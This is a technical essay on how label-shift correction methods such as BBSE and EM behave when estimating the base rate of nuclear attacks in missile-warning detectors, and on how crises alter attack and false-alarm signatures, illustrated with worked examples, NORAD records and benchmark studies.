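A crisis can change within hours, so a warning centre would want an estimate that changes with it. The simplest method is to apply BBSE or EM to a sliding window of recent events. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window reduces the estimation error but makes the estimate less current. They left the problem to future work in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for their own method in 2026. At Buckley's quiet rate, a window of 100 missiles would cover five to 17 shifts, which is far too long to detect a crisis that began the same day. In the EM example, a window of ten quiet events would react quickly but give almost any strong alarm a high posterior.

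*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) describes a more elaborate method that updates the prior along with the base rate. It starts from equal class shares. After each update, it resets the prior so that its imaginary cases are divided among the classes in the proportions currently estimated. A constant c sets the number of imaginary cases. Lowering c makes each step larger, so the estimate reacts faster but can drift away from the truth.

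Hu and Barria tested the method on large image collections with many classes, some much rarer than others. In one CIFAR-100 test, the estimated class shares diverged from the true shares by 0.053 for their batch version, 0.082 for the online version and 0.109 for EM.

Neither version suits a detector with two classes and almost no attacks. With two classes, their batch update settles where

b = (A − 1) / (N − 2),

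where N is the number of events and A is the sum of their attack probabilities at base rate b. In effect the formula subtracts one case from each class, which matters little when a class has dozens of cases. For the single alarm among 50 quiet events, the only positive base rate that satisfies it is an absurd 0.999. An estimate that starts from equal class shares moves away from that value and eventually falls below zero.

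The online formula has a similar flaw. Once the estimated base rate is low, each clear non-attack reduces it by about 1/c, while even a certain attack barely raises it. With c at 1,000, about ten clear non-attacks would take the estimate from one in a hundred to zero, and the next would make it negative. The operators could prevent this by setting a minimum base rate, but the estimate would then stay at that minimum in a quiet period. The first alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99 would have a posterior of 0.09 if the minimum were one in a thousand and 0.0001 if it were one in a million.

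## Do attack and non-attack signatures stay the same in a crisis?

EM, BBSE and their variants all rely on signatures staying the same in a crisis. This assumption is reasonable for a single missile but much harder to defend for attacks as a class, because an adversary can attack in many ways and the crisis will influence which one it chooses.

### What physics holds constant

Politics doesn't affect how bright a missile's plume is or how long its engines burn. The brightness depends on the engines, the propellant and the surrounding air. The burn time depends on how much propellant the missile carries and how fast the engines consume it.

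American analysts have long relied on this regularity. According to The Space Review, they assessed new Soviet missiles by combining burn times and trajectories measured by Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites with signals intercepted from the rockets. The measurements would have been of little use if a missile's burn time changed with political tension. An adversary also can't replace its missiles during a crisis, since a new booster takes years to develop.

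A second argument for stability relies on how the source data are made, not on physics. Label shift requires the signatures in a crisis to match those in the source data. The source data on attacks don't describe peacetime, because the detector's builders have to simulate them, and they can simulate the attacks that a crisis would produce. If the adversary has a single war plan and the builders know it, the attack signature in the source data is already the crisis signature.

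Both arguments have limits. Physics fixes how a given booster burns, but the brightness a satellite records over time also depends on how the missile climbs. For example, Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008) describes how a plume appears dimmer as the missile passes through altitudes of roughly 70 to 90 km. The second argument assumes the builders can predict which weapons the adversary would use and in what proportions.

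### A class is a mixture of subtypes

Suppose that each attack subtype j has a fixed signature pⱼ(x), and that πⱼ is its share of attack events. The signature of the whole class is then

p(x|attack) = Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x).

If a crisis changes the shares to πⱼ′, the class signature changes by

q(x|attack) − p(x|attack) = Σⱼ (πⱼ′ − πⱼ) pⱼ(x).

With two subtypes, the change is (π₁′ − π₁)(p₁(x) − p₂(x)). It is zero for every x only if the shares stay the same or both subtypes produce the same distribution of sensor readings. The label-shift assumption can therefore fail even if every booster burns as before and the builders simulated each subtype perfectly.

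Suppose the builders think an adversary is equally likely to launch 200 missiles from silos or ten from submarines. They simulate both plans equally often, so about 95% of their attack events are silo missiles. If the detector flags 99% of silo missiles and 60% of submarine missiles, its measured hit rate is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.97.

If the adversary chooses the submarine plan, the hit rate is 0.60, but BBSE still uses 0.97 and will therefore underestimate the base rate. The detector's probabilities will also be wrong. If 1% of silo missiles and 80% of submarine missiles have a very short flight time, about 5% of the simulated attack events have one, compared with 80% of events in the actual attack. The detector's likelihood ratio for a very short flight time is therefore too low by a factor of 16.

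The builders' forecast in this example was reasonable. The two plans may have been equally likely, but the adversary will carry out only one, so the actual shares are 100% and 0%. The 95% and 5% in the source data reflect uncertainty about an attack that hasn't happened, and neither plan would produce those proportions.

The methods can tolerate some changes in the mixture of subtypes. BBSE needs only the overall hit rate to stay the same, so one subtype can replace another if the detector flags both equally often. The builders could also make each subtype a separate class, and a change in their shares would then be a label shift.

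### Salvos, submarines and trajectories

The number of missiles helps distinguish an attack from a false alarm, but an adversary can easily change it. Petrov doubted the 1983 warning partly because it showed only five missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out that he also knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. His reasoning about the number of missiles works if any nuclear attack would be an all-out first strike. But a state in a crisis might launch only one or two missiles to show resolve without starting a full-scale nuclear war, and a detector that learned the same rule from simulated salvos of hundreds could give that strike a low probability.

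The choice between silos and submarines changes where an attack starts and how long it takes. Silos stay in one place, so a launch from a known silo field is evidence of the missile's type. A submarine can move close to an enemy's coast and may also be able to fire on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than the path that needs the least energy. *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) models both kinds of flight for the American Trident II submarine missile.

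| Trajectory | Range | Highest point | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,400 km | 1,340 km | 29.2 minutes |
| Standard | 1,850 km | 450 km | 12.5 minutes |
| Depressed | 3,000 km | 155 km | 10.1 minutes |
| Depressed | 1,850 km | 120 km | 7.2 minutes |

Every row has the same booster, but the flight time varies by a factor of four. The angle of descent also varies with the trajectory. At a range of 1,850 km, a warhead re-enters the dense atmosphere at about 40 degrees on a standard trajectory and at 5 to 10 degrees on a depressed one.

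A short missile flight can also mean that data from one kind of sensor arrives too late to use. Gronlund and Wright estimated that launching land-based missiles in response to a submarine attack would take about ten minutes, not counting time for a decision. They thought radar would probably not confirm the attack within those ten minutes. A detector trained on infrared and radar data together might have to classify such an attack from infrared data alone.

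Builders would need intelligence to decide how large a share of simulated attacks should use depressed trajectories. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that Soviet submarine missiles were unlikely to use them and expected the missiles to fly standard trajectories. Builders who followed this judgement would have simulated almost no depressed-trajectory attacks. Ten years later, Gronlund and Wright concluded that existing American and former Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases on depressed trajectories at ranges of up to about 2,000 km. Their conclusion is compatible with the CIA's, because they were calculating what the missiles could do and the CIA was judging what Soviet commanders would do. A crisis could change what commanders would do with the same missiles.

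Gronlund and Wright proposed an arms-control rule that would limit how low existing submarine missiles could fly in tests. The rule would make a low-trajectory attack harder to prepare, but it would also prevent detector builders from recording real flights on these trajectories, so they would have only simulations.

A country's own precautions can change what an attack on it looks like. In January 1992 the United States kept about 200 strategic bombers at 13 bases, and in a crisis it could have dispersed them to roughly 75 more. An attack on the dispersed bombers would have had many more targets. A detector trained on simulated attacks against the 13 peacetime bases would have had no examples of missiles heading for the others.

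### Gliders, cruise missiles and attacks on sensors

A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a rocket booster, as a ballistic warhead does, but then glides through the atmosphere for much of its flight. According to Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), the American HTV-2 test glider was supposed to spend about 75% of its 7,600 km flight below an altitude of 100 km, whereas a warhead on an efficient 10,000 km ballistic trajectory rises to about 1,500 km. A detector that used only boost-phase data might treat the two similarly, but one that also used later data would receive quite different inputs for each.

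Researchers disagree about how bright gliders are in infrared. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, concluded that existing satellites could readily detect typical gliders. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, found inconsistencies in that study's assumptions, and their own detailed simulation of the airflow gave lower emissions. A glider's brightness doesn't depend on whether there is a crisis, but detector builders would have to choose a value for it before they could simulate an attack with gliders. A wrong choice would matter more if a crisis made gliders a larger share of the likely attack.

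Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers emit only weak infrared signatures compared with a ballistic missile's plume. Hayes doubts that the American system, which focuses on ballistic missiles, can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. A weapon that the sensors miss altogether is a different problem from a changed signature, because it produces no sensor event and so doesn't count towards the attack base rate. If an adversary attacked only with such weapons, the attack base rate would be zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would give no warning.

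An adversary might also attack the warning sensors before its main strike. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, SI 534-16, allows for such damage by requiring "endurable" parts of the system to keep working through all phases of a conflict, with a gradual and predictable loss of performance. Hayes expects reports from these parts to be slower, less frequent and of lower quality. Both attack and non-attack data would then change, because a satellite launcher also looks different when the system observing it is damaged.

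Losing a radar to enemy action would be strong evidence of an attack. But if a detector was trained only on data from working sensors, it could treat the missing radar data as a failure to confirm the launch and lower the probability of attack. Builders couldn't fix this by treating every outage as hostile, because accidents can also cause outages. In December 2010 and January 2011, burst water pipes at Strategic Command's headquarters caused significant outages and displaced staff for several days.

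### Non-attacks in a conventional war

Non-attacks are also a mixture of different events, and a conventional war can change their proportions within a day. In one night in January 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with 242 drones, 13 ballistic missiles, 22 cruise missiles and a missile that can carry nuclear warheads (Gak, Tarasova-Markina and colleagues, 2026, *Russia strikes western Ukraine with Oreshnik ballistic missile*). Nuclear warning satellites observe conventional wars as well. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two such satellite systems, SBIRS and DSP, warned American and Israeli forces of Iran's strikes in April and October 2024.

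Suppose that 99% of peacetime non-attacks are false tracks and 1% are conventional ballistic missiles, and that a detector flags 0.1% of the false tracks and 5% of the missiles. Its overall false-flag rate is about 0.15%. If a war raises the missiles' share of non-attacks to 30%, that rate rises about tenfold, to 1.6%, even though the detector performs as well as before on each kind of event. BBSE would still subtract the old rate and count most of the extra flags as attacks.

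Builders can do more about changes in non-attack signatures than about changes in attack signatures, because conventional wars provide real recordings. They could add data from Ukraine and the Middle East to the non-attack class. However, the mix of events in that class would still reflect past wars, and a war in another region could involve different missiles, launch sites and salvo sizes.

Some historical evidence suggests that non-attacks changed as tension rose. Hayes reports that when Cold War tension returned in the early 1980s, American warning crews held more than twice as many routine conferences as in the late 1970s, but four times as many conferences to evaluate possible threats. None of the events that prompted these conferences was an attack. If tension had simply produced more events of the same kinds, and crews had judged them by the same standards, both numbers should have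 risen by about the same factor. The counts don't show whether the events looked more threatening or the crews became more suspicious.

### Oreshnik and other dual-capable missiles

Conventional launches of missiles that can also carry nuclear warheads are especially hard to classify. The United States has avoided this problem with its long-range ballistic missiles by arming them only with nuclear warheads. Wright and Tracy explain that long-range gliders were appealing after 2001 partly because a conventional strike with a glider seemed less likely than one with a ballistic missile to look like the start of a nuclear attack.

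Russia has used a dual-capable ballistic missile in war. The Oreshnik is a mobile, intermediate-range missile that can carry several nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia first fired it at the city of Dnipro in November 2024, then at a target in western Ukraine near the Polish border in January 2026, and a third time in May 2026. There had been no fourth strike by September, when Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* that a Russian lawmaker had threatened one.

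All three strikes were conventional, so they belong to the non-attack class. A detector built before November 2024 would have had no Oreshnik combat launches in its non-attack data. Suppose its builders had expected the missile's launch profile in 1% of nuclear attacks and in one non-attack in 100,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If three of the next 10,000 non-attacks were Oreshnik strikes, the ratio would fall to about 33. It would fall even if Russia's plans for nuclear attack stayed the same, because the strikes make the profile more common among non-attacks.

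More recordings may not help distinguish nuclear Oreshniks from conventional ones. If both have the same booster, launch sites and flight path, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, as it would be for nuclear and conventional Tomahawks. The probability that a given Oreshnik is nuclear then depends on the share of Oreshniks that Russia fires with nuclear warheads. Three conventional strikes are some evidence about that share in the present war, but weak evidence about what it would be in a crisis in which Russia was considering nuclear use.

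### Exercises and tests

Warning crews have ways to mark their own side's activity. Under SI 534-16, voice reports in an exercise begin with the word "exercise" spoken three times. The instruction puts planned American and Canadian launches in a separate category and divides them by whether the sensors are likely to detect them and whether they could become reportable events.

An adversary's exercises don't come with such labels, and preparations for a drill and for a strike can look much the same to an intelligence analyst. On 12 June 2026, Ukraine's air force warned that Russia might fire an Oreshnik missile that day, while other reports suggested that Russian forces were holding launch drills (Orlova, 2026, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*).

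A drill adds events to the satellite data only if it includes a missile launch, because otherwise there is no plume to detect. Even a drill without a launch may lead analysts to raise their prior. If the forces are rehearsing a nuclear strike with live missiles, the launches could resemble a real strike in number, timing and trajectory. Governments might also cancel routine tests in a crisis for fear of a misunderstanding. That would remove a familiar kind of non-attack from the data, so a larger share of the remaining non-attacks would be unfamiliar.

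### Changes in how crews report events

A detector might receive reports that crews have already screened instead of raw sensor data. The crews' rules for releasing reports then become part of both the attack and non-attack signatures, and SI 534-16 allows some of those rules to change in a crisis.

The instruction sets different standards for two kinds of warning. Strategic warning supports national leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons and has to be unambiguous. Theatre warning alerts forces in a region to shorter-range missiles that may arrive within minutes, so theatre commanders have adopted a policy called "assured" warning. They accept less certain reports, and more false ones, to get warning as fast as possible.

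Assured warning doesn't violate the label-shift assumption by itself, because it is a standing policy that would also have applied to the theatre reports in the source data. But a regional war would increase theatre reports as a share of all reports, so a larger share of non-attacks would have passed through the less strict process. The two systems also share some satellites and ground facilities. The instruction lists putting a theatre missile in the wrong warning category as a recognised error, and there would be many more chances to make it on a day with hundreds of theatre missiles.

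Another rule can change during the crisis itself. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, which reduces the risk of sending one by accident. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action. More accidental reports would then enter the non-attack class just when analysts wanted to estimate the base rate. Since each commander decides separately, the false-report rate could rise at one site and stay the same at another. Hayes doesn't say how many errors the second action prevents, so the size of the effect is unknown. Neither release rule would affect a detector that worked directly from sensor data.

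### Outages, retasking and new satellites

Sensor changes affect even a detector that uses raw data. The theatre system counts an area as fully covered only when all of it has stereo coverage, and its crews must report a change in capability that lasts more than two minutes. Builders could give the detector this status information as an extra input, but they would then need examples of attacks and non-attacks for each combination of working sensors, including combinations that have rarely or never occurred. If both main sites for processing strategic warning failed completely, the backup operation would also use its own rules for releasing and classifying reports.

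Operators can change the data by pointing sensors at different places. SBIRS satellites can scan large areas or focus on smaller ones, and operators can task the sensors independently, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. Before an Iranian attack on American forces in Iraq, intelligence suggested that missile launches were likely, so the Space Force focused staring sensors on Iran's launch sites. According to *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 1)*, the resulting precise tracks gave troops enough time to take cover.

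Retasking is useful for warning, but it complicates label-shift methods. Closer observation could produce more precise tracks from the watched sites and pick up dim launches that a wide scan would miss. Events from those sites would then look different from earlier ones, and there might be more of them, even if the adversary's launches had not changed. Because the crisis prompts the retasking, this change would tend to coincide with any change in the base rate.

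New satellites have a similar effect over a longer period. The Space Force has envisaged having more than 90 missile warning and tracking satellites in low orbit and 27 in medium orbit before the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable*. Data from the older satellites, which orbit much higher, would not match what the new ones record.

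### The gap between peacetime and crisis data

Messmer, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decision-making. She argues that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. She also says each nuclear crisis depends on its context, including the history and strategic culture of the states involved.

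Her article is a short argument about nuclear decision-making in general, and she doesn't measure the gap, but her point about context fits the mixture problem. Whether a state would begin with a limited strike or an all-out salvo depends on its leaders' beliefs as well as its weapons, and evidence about one state or crisis may be a poor guide to another.

The table shows which changes are compatible with label shift for a detector trained on peacetime non-attacks and a fixed mix of simulated attacks.

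| Change in a crisis | Class affected | Does label shift survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become more or less likely, with the same subtypes in the same shares | Neither | Yes |
| Limited strike instead of a large salvo | Attack | No, if the detector uses the number or timing of missiles |
| Submarine launch instead of silo launch | Attack | No, if the detector uses launch point, missile type or flight time |
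| Depressed instead of standard trajectory | Attack | No |
| Glide vehicles instead of ballistic warheads | Attack | Possibly, if the detector uses only the boost phase |
| Cruise missiles instead of ballistic missiles | Attack | No, and some attacks may produce no sensor event |
| Attack on sensors first | Both | No |
| Conventional missile war | Non-attack | No, unless the source data already contain a similar mix |
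| More live exercises, or fewer routine tests | Non-attack | No, if their share of non-attacks changes |
| Conventional use of a dual-capable missile such as the Oreshnik | Non-attack | No, if such launches were rarer or absent in the source data |
| Theatre "assured" warning | Mainly non-attack | Yes, if theatre reports keep the same share of each class |
| Single-action release | Mainly non-attack | Only if the detector uses raw sensor data |
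| Sensor outages and retasking | Both | No, unless the detector accounts for sensor status and has suitable training data |

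## How wrong does the corrected probability become when signatures change?

The size and direction of the error depend on which class's signatures change and on how rare attacks are. The two invented cases below use the detector from the 400-event example, with a hit rate s of 0.95 and a false-flag rate f of 0.01. Half of its training data is attacks.

### More false flags, but no attacks

A conventional war breaks out and raises the false-flag rate from 0.01 to 0.03. Nobody launches a nuclear attack. The detector flags about 12 of the next 400 events, and BBSE, which still uses the old rate, attributes only four of those flags to non-attacks. It estimates the base rate as

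(0.03 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.021.

At that base rate, an event that scores 0.99 has a corrected probability of 0.68. If all 12 flagged events scored 0.99 and crews raised an alarm at any probability above 0.5, they would raise 12 false alarms. With the peacetime base rate of one in a million, each event would have a probability of about 0.0001 and crews would raise no alarms, so in this case the correction itself causes the false alarms.

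Much smaller changes in signatures also affect the corrected probability. In every row of this table, the true base rate is zero and BBSE assumes a false-flag rate of 0.01.

| Actual false-flag rate | BBSE estimate of the base rate | Corrected probability of an event that scored 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.52 |
| 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.68 |
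| 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.81 |

Collecting more events makes this error harder to notice. With 400 events, the standard error of the 0.021 estimate is 0.009, so an analyst might still suspect that the true rate was close to zero. With 10,000 events, the standard error falls to 0.002, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

The change also affects the likelihood ratio. If the pattern behind a score of 0.99 has become three times as common among non-attacks, its true likelihood ratio falls from 99 to 33. At a true base rate of one in a thousand, the event's correct probability would be 0.03. BBSE would estimate a base rate of about 0.022, and the correction would still use the old ratio of 99, giving a probability of 0.69. The base-rate error multiplies the odds by about 23 and the likelihood-ratio error multiplies them by another 3, so the corrected odds would be about 70 times too high.

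### A change towards attacks that are harder to recognise

In the other case, the false-flag rate stays at 0.01 but the adversary's choice of attack changes. The builders simulated attacks that were 90% subtype A, which the detector flags 98% of the time, and 10% subtype B, which it flags 68% of the time. The overall hit rate was

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95.

In the crisis, 30% of attack events belong to A and 70% to B, so the hit rate falls to 0.77. At a true base rate of 1%, BBSE now estimates 0.81%, a modest error. The estimate would remain about 19% below the true rate however common attacks became.

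The likelihood ratio is a bigger problem. A sensor reading that only B produces is seven times as common among real attacks as it was among simulated ones, because B's share has risen from 10% to 70%. The detector therefore understates the reading's likelihood ratio by a factor of seven. If such a reading scored 0.99, the correct probability of attack at a base rate of 1% would be 0.88, but the corrected output is 0.45. Crews who raise an alarm only above 0.5 would not raise one. Knowing the true base rate would increase the output only to 0.5, which is still too low for an alarm.

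The detector makes the opposite error for readings that only A produces. A's share of attacks has fallen to a third of what it was, so a score of 0.99 should now lead to a probability of 0.25, not 0.45. In general, the likelihood ratio for readings that only one subtype produces should be multiplied by that subtype's new share of attacks divided by its old share. If the builders had made B only 1% of their simulated attacks, the detector would have understated B's likelihood ratio by a factor of 70.

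### Which change matters more when attacks are rare

The extra false flags lead to false alarms, and the unfamiliar attacks lead to missed ones. A single formula covers the effect of both changes on BBSE. If the actual rates are s′ and f′ but the method uses s and f, then with many events the error in the estimated base rate is

[ (f′ − f)(1 − q) + (s′ − s) q ] / (s − f),

where q is the true base rate. The change in the hit rate counts only in proportion to q, so at low base rates it hardly matters. The change in the false-flag rate counts almost in full.

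If nothing else has changed, analysts would have to know the false-flag rate to within about 0.94 times the base rate to keep the error smaller than the base rate itself. At a base rate of one in a hundred, this detector's false-flag rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 0.019 without exceeding that limit. At one in a thousand, it could change by less than a tenth of its value. At one in a million, it could change by no more than about one part in 10,000, and no real detector is likely to be that stable.

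A fall in the false-flag rate can hide an attack. If governments cancel routine missile tests in a crisis and the rate drops from 0.010 to 0.008, a true base rate of 0.002 produces slightly fewer flags than non-attacks alone would have produced at the old rate. BBSE's estimate of the base rate is then negative, and clipping it to zero would make the corrected probability of attack zero, even for a flag caused by a real attack.

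The errors can also cancel in the estimated base rate. If both hypothetical changes happen together and the true base rate is 10%, the detector flags 0.77 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 10.4% of events, and BBSE returns exactly 10%. The probabilities for individual events are still wrong. If every pattern has become three times as common among non-attacks, a reading specific to A that scored 0.99 has a true likelihood ratio of 11, because it is also a third as common among attacks. The corrected output is 0.92 when the right answer is 0.55. So even if a later count confirmed the 10%, it would not show that the detector had judged individual events correctly.

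### What EM converges to

EM uses the scores as well as the flags, so its error depends on how the extra flagged events score. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization*, write the likelihood in a form that shows what happens. With many events, EM chooses the base rate b that maximises

E[ log( b p(x|attack) + (1 − b) p(x|non-attack) ) ],

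where the average is over the new events. The same b minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, between the new data and a mixture of the two old signatures.

Wu and colleagues assume that the signatures haven't changed. If so, setting b to the true base rate makes the mixture match the new data exactly. If the signatures have changed, there may be no b that gives an exact match. EM still converges, but to the best-fitting mixture of the old signatures. Its estimate of b is then the weight on the old attack signature that best fits the new data, which can be very different from the true share of attacks.

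A detector might give a strong reading, a weak one or none. Attacks produce a strong reading 90% of the time, a weak one 5% and none 5%. Non-attacks used to produce a strong reading 0.1% of the time and a weak one 0.9%. If strong and weak readings both count as flags, s is 0.95 and f is 0.01, as before. If f then rises to 0.03 and there are no attacks, BBSE estimates the share of attacks as 0.021 whichever reading has become more common, while EM's estimate depends on which one has.

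| Source of the extra false flags | EM's base rate | Corrected probability after a strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak readings only | 0.0002 | 0.12 |
| Both, in their old proportions | 0.003 | 0.70 |
| Strong readings only | 0.022 | 0.95 |

EM does much better than BBSE if the new false flags are weak, because attacks rarely produce weak readings and so can't account for many of them. It does no better if the false flags are strong, as they would be if a conventional salvo resembled a nuclear one.

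EM can also do worse than BBSE. In the case of changing subtypes, suppose the detector reports whether a flag looks like A or like B, and non-attacks trigger each kind of flag 0.5% of the time. When the true base rate is 1%, EM estimates 0.39% and BBSE estimates 0.81%. The old attack signature contains many A flags and few B flags, so EM attributes most of the extra B flags to non-attacks. An event with a B flag then gets a corrected probability of 0.05, when the correct probability is 0.49.

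If a detector has only two outputs, flag or no flag, EM and BBSE give the same base rate whenever BBSE's estimate is between zero and one. Even if the fitted mixture is wrong, it then matches the observed flag rate exactly, so analysts would see no sign of a poor fit.

### American warning conferences, 1977 to 1983

Historical records can show what the first kind of error might look like. Marsh's 1985 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, gives NORAD's yearly counts of warning conferences, which Hayes used to compare the early 1980s with the late 1970s. The 1983 count was 4.0 times the 1977 to 1979 average for evaluations of possible threats, and 2.4 times the average for routine conferences.

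The estimates below treat each conference as an event and each evaluation of a possible threat as a flag, although the records don't come from an automatic detector. None of the events was an attack, so every flag was false. Without attacks, we can't measure the hit rate from these data, so the estimates assume it is 0.95. The first set of estimates uses the false-flag rate from 1977 alone, and the second uses the combined rate for 1977 to 1979.

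| Year | Routine conferences | Evaluations of possible threats | Share flagged | Inferred base rate, from 1977 | Inferred base rate, from 1977–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 2.7% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 6.5% | 4.1% | (baseline) |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 4.8% | 2.3% | (baseline) |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0 (clipped) |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 6.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
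| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 7.2% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

An estimator calibrated with the 1977 false-flag rate would have estimated that nearly 5% of events in 1983 were nuclear attacks, or more than 170 in a year that had none. An event with a likelihood ratio of 99 would have had a corrected probability of 0.84. The estimate is more than seven standard errors above zero, so sampling error doesn't explain it. Using the longer baseline reduces the 1983 estimate to 3.0%, which still gives the same event a probability of 0.76.

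Marsh offered three explanations for the growing number of conferences but didn't estimate how much each contributed. Operators had to calibrate and test new, more sensitive sensors. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a missile display conference. Any of these could have changed the share of events that crews flagged when there was no attack, and the revised criteria would have done so even if the events had looked the same.

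Threat assessment conferences, the next step in the warning chain, show a different trend. All six took place between 1978 and 1980, two in each year, mostly before evaluations increased. There were none from 1981 to 1983, despite 659 evaluations. An estimator that counted only these conferences as flags would have put the base rate at 0.2% in 1978, 0.05% in 1980 and zero in 1983, when the other estimator peaked.

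This decline may also reflect a change in procedure. According to Marsh, the sensor sites' displays showed no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. By 1985, she wrote, NORAD's commander would probably respond to that by stopping the process and looking for a fault instead of calling a threat assessment conference. A system still set to the old rate of such conferences would then have overestimated the rate of false flags, and could have classified a few real flags as false.

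Marsh's calculation also assumes stable error rates, since she explicitly assumed peacetime conditions and used a constant rate of one false alarm a year. For land-based missiles, she calculated that two independent false alarms would overlap for long enough to trigger a retaliatory launch no more than about once in 19,500 years. But if a crisis tripled the rate of false alarms, the interval would fall ninefold, to about 2,200 years, because there would be three times as many alarms and each would be three times as likely to coincide with another. The interval would be shorter still if one cause could set off both kinds of sensor. Although dual phenomenology makes false warnings much rarer, it makes their frequency more sensitive to a change in error rates.

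### Experiments with changed signatures

Most tests of label-shift methods keep the signatures fixed. *RLSbench* was an early large-scale attempt to change both the signatures and the base rates. It used 14 collections of images, text and tabular data, each with natural differences between source and target. For example, tumour images came from different hospitals, and satellite photographs from different regions and years. *RLSbench* then varied the class shares in the target data at several levels of severity, which gave 560 source–target pairs. The study trained more than 30,000 models.

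RLSbench tested 13 methods for adapting a classifier to new data. When the class shares changed little, these methods often beat a classifier trained only on source data. When the shares changed severely, nearly all of them did worse on the image datasets. The paper then added two corrections to the methods. The first balanced the classes during training, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the target data. The second reweighted the trained classifier's outputs with an estimate of the new base rates, as label-shift methods do. Together, these often improved accuracy by two to ten percentage points when class shares changed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same.

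This is the best evidence that correction can still help after signatures change. It includes a version of the subtype problem, because in some of the image tests each class was a broad category that contained different kinds of object in the source and target data. The developers describe these changes as benign compared with others in the benchmark. In these tests, reweighting didn't harm even the methods it slightly hurt elsewhere.

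But the results measure accuracy across all classes, which is a poor guide to the probability of one very rare class. Many of the improvements also depended on retraining, which would be impractical in a crisis. Using labels from the target data to choose when to stop training raised accuracy by about two points on images and eight on tabular data, but builders of an attack detector would have no labelled attacks from the crisis.

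The developers found that the accuracy of the estimated class shares depended on how the signatures had changed, and left a mathematical account of this to future work. Later research has often kept the stricter assumption that signatures stay fixed. Wu and colleagues, for example, still required this in 2025 and called it a common assumption.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller but more controlled test in September 2026. They generated two-dimensional points from five classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution around its own centre. They then changed the class shares sharply, cutting one class from 35% of the data to 1% and raising another from 10% to 37%. In half of the tests they also multiplied the variance of every class in the target data by 1.2, which spreads the points about 10% further from their centres. Finally, they built sets of labels that should contain the true label 90% of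 the time.

| Target sample size | True class weights | BBSE weights | Li and colleagues' confidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.2% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 87.3% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| 5,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 50,000 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

The table shows how often the sets contained the true label after the variance changed. The true weights gave the intended 90% when the signatures were unchanged, but about 87% at every sample size when the signatures changed, so even knowing the base rates exactly didn't repair the probabilities. BBSE did almost as well as the true weights, so most of the shortfall came from the changed signatures rather than from the estimated weights.

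The confidence region reached 90% coverage only with small samples, where it happened to be wide enough to make up for the error. With larger samples it was too narrow to do so. Li and colleagues warn that the result is specific to their design. They saw a similar pattern in photographs of street scenes, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Trailers' share of objects was 26 times as large in Boston, and coverage with the true weights was again below 90%.

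The change that caused the loss of three percentage points has a larger effect on a detector that must almost never raise a false flag. If non-attack scores follow a normal distribution and the flag threshold is set so that 1% of them exceed it, multiplying their variance by 1.2 raises the false-flag rate to 1.7%. With no attacks, BBSE would then estimate a base rate of 0.7%, and an event that scored 0.99 would have a corrected probability of 0.42. If the threshold initially allowed one false flag in a million, the same increase in variance would raise the rate to about seven in a million.

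### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have evidence on whether a test's error rates stay the same when a disease becomes more common. They call the hit rate sensitivity, and they call the share of healthy people who test negative specificity, which is one minus the false-flag rate.

The usual teaching supports the label-shift assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", but mentions in passing that some features of a study or population can make them vary with prevalence too.

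*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models one way this happens. People have the disease if an underlying quantity exceeds a fixed threshold, and prevalence changes because the average of that quantity changes. As prevalence rises, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Both vary by 30%, and the likelihood ratios change tenfold. A plausible reason is that the sick are now further above the threshold and easier to identify, while more of the healthy are just below it and easily mistaken for sick.

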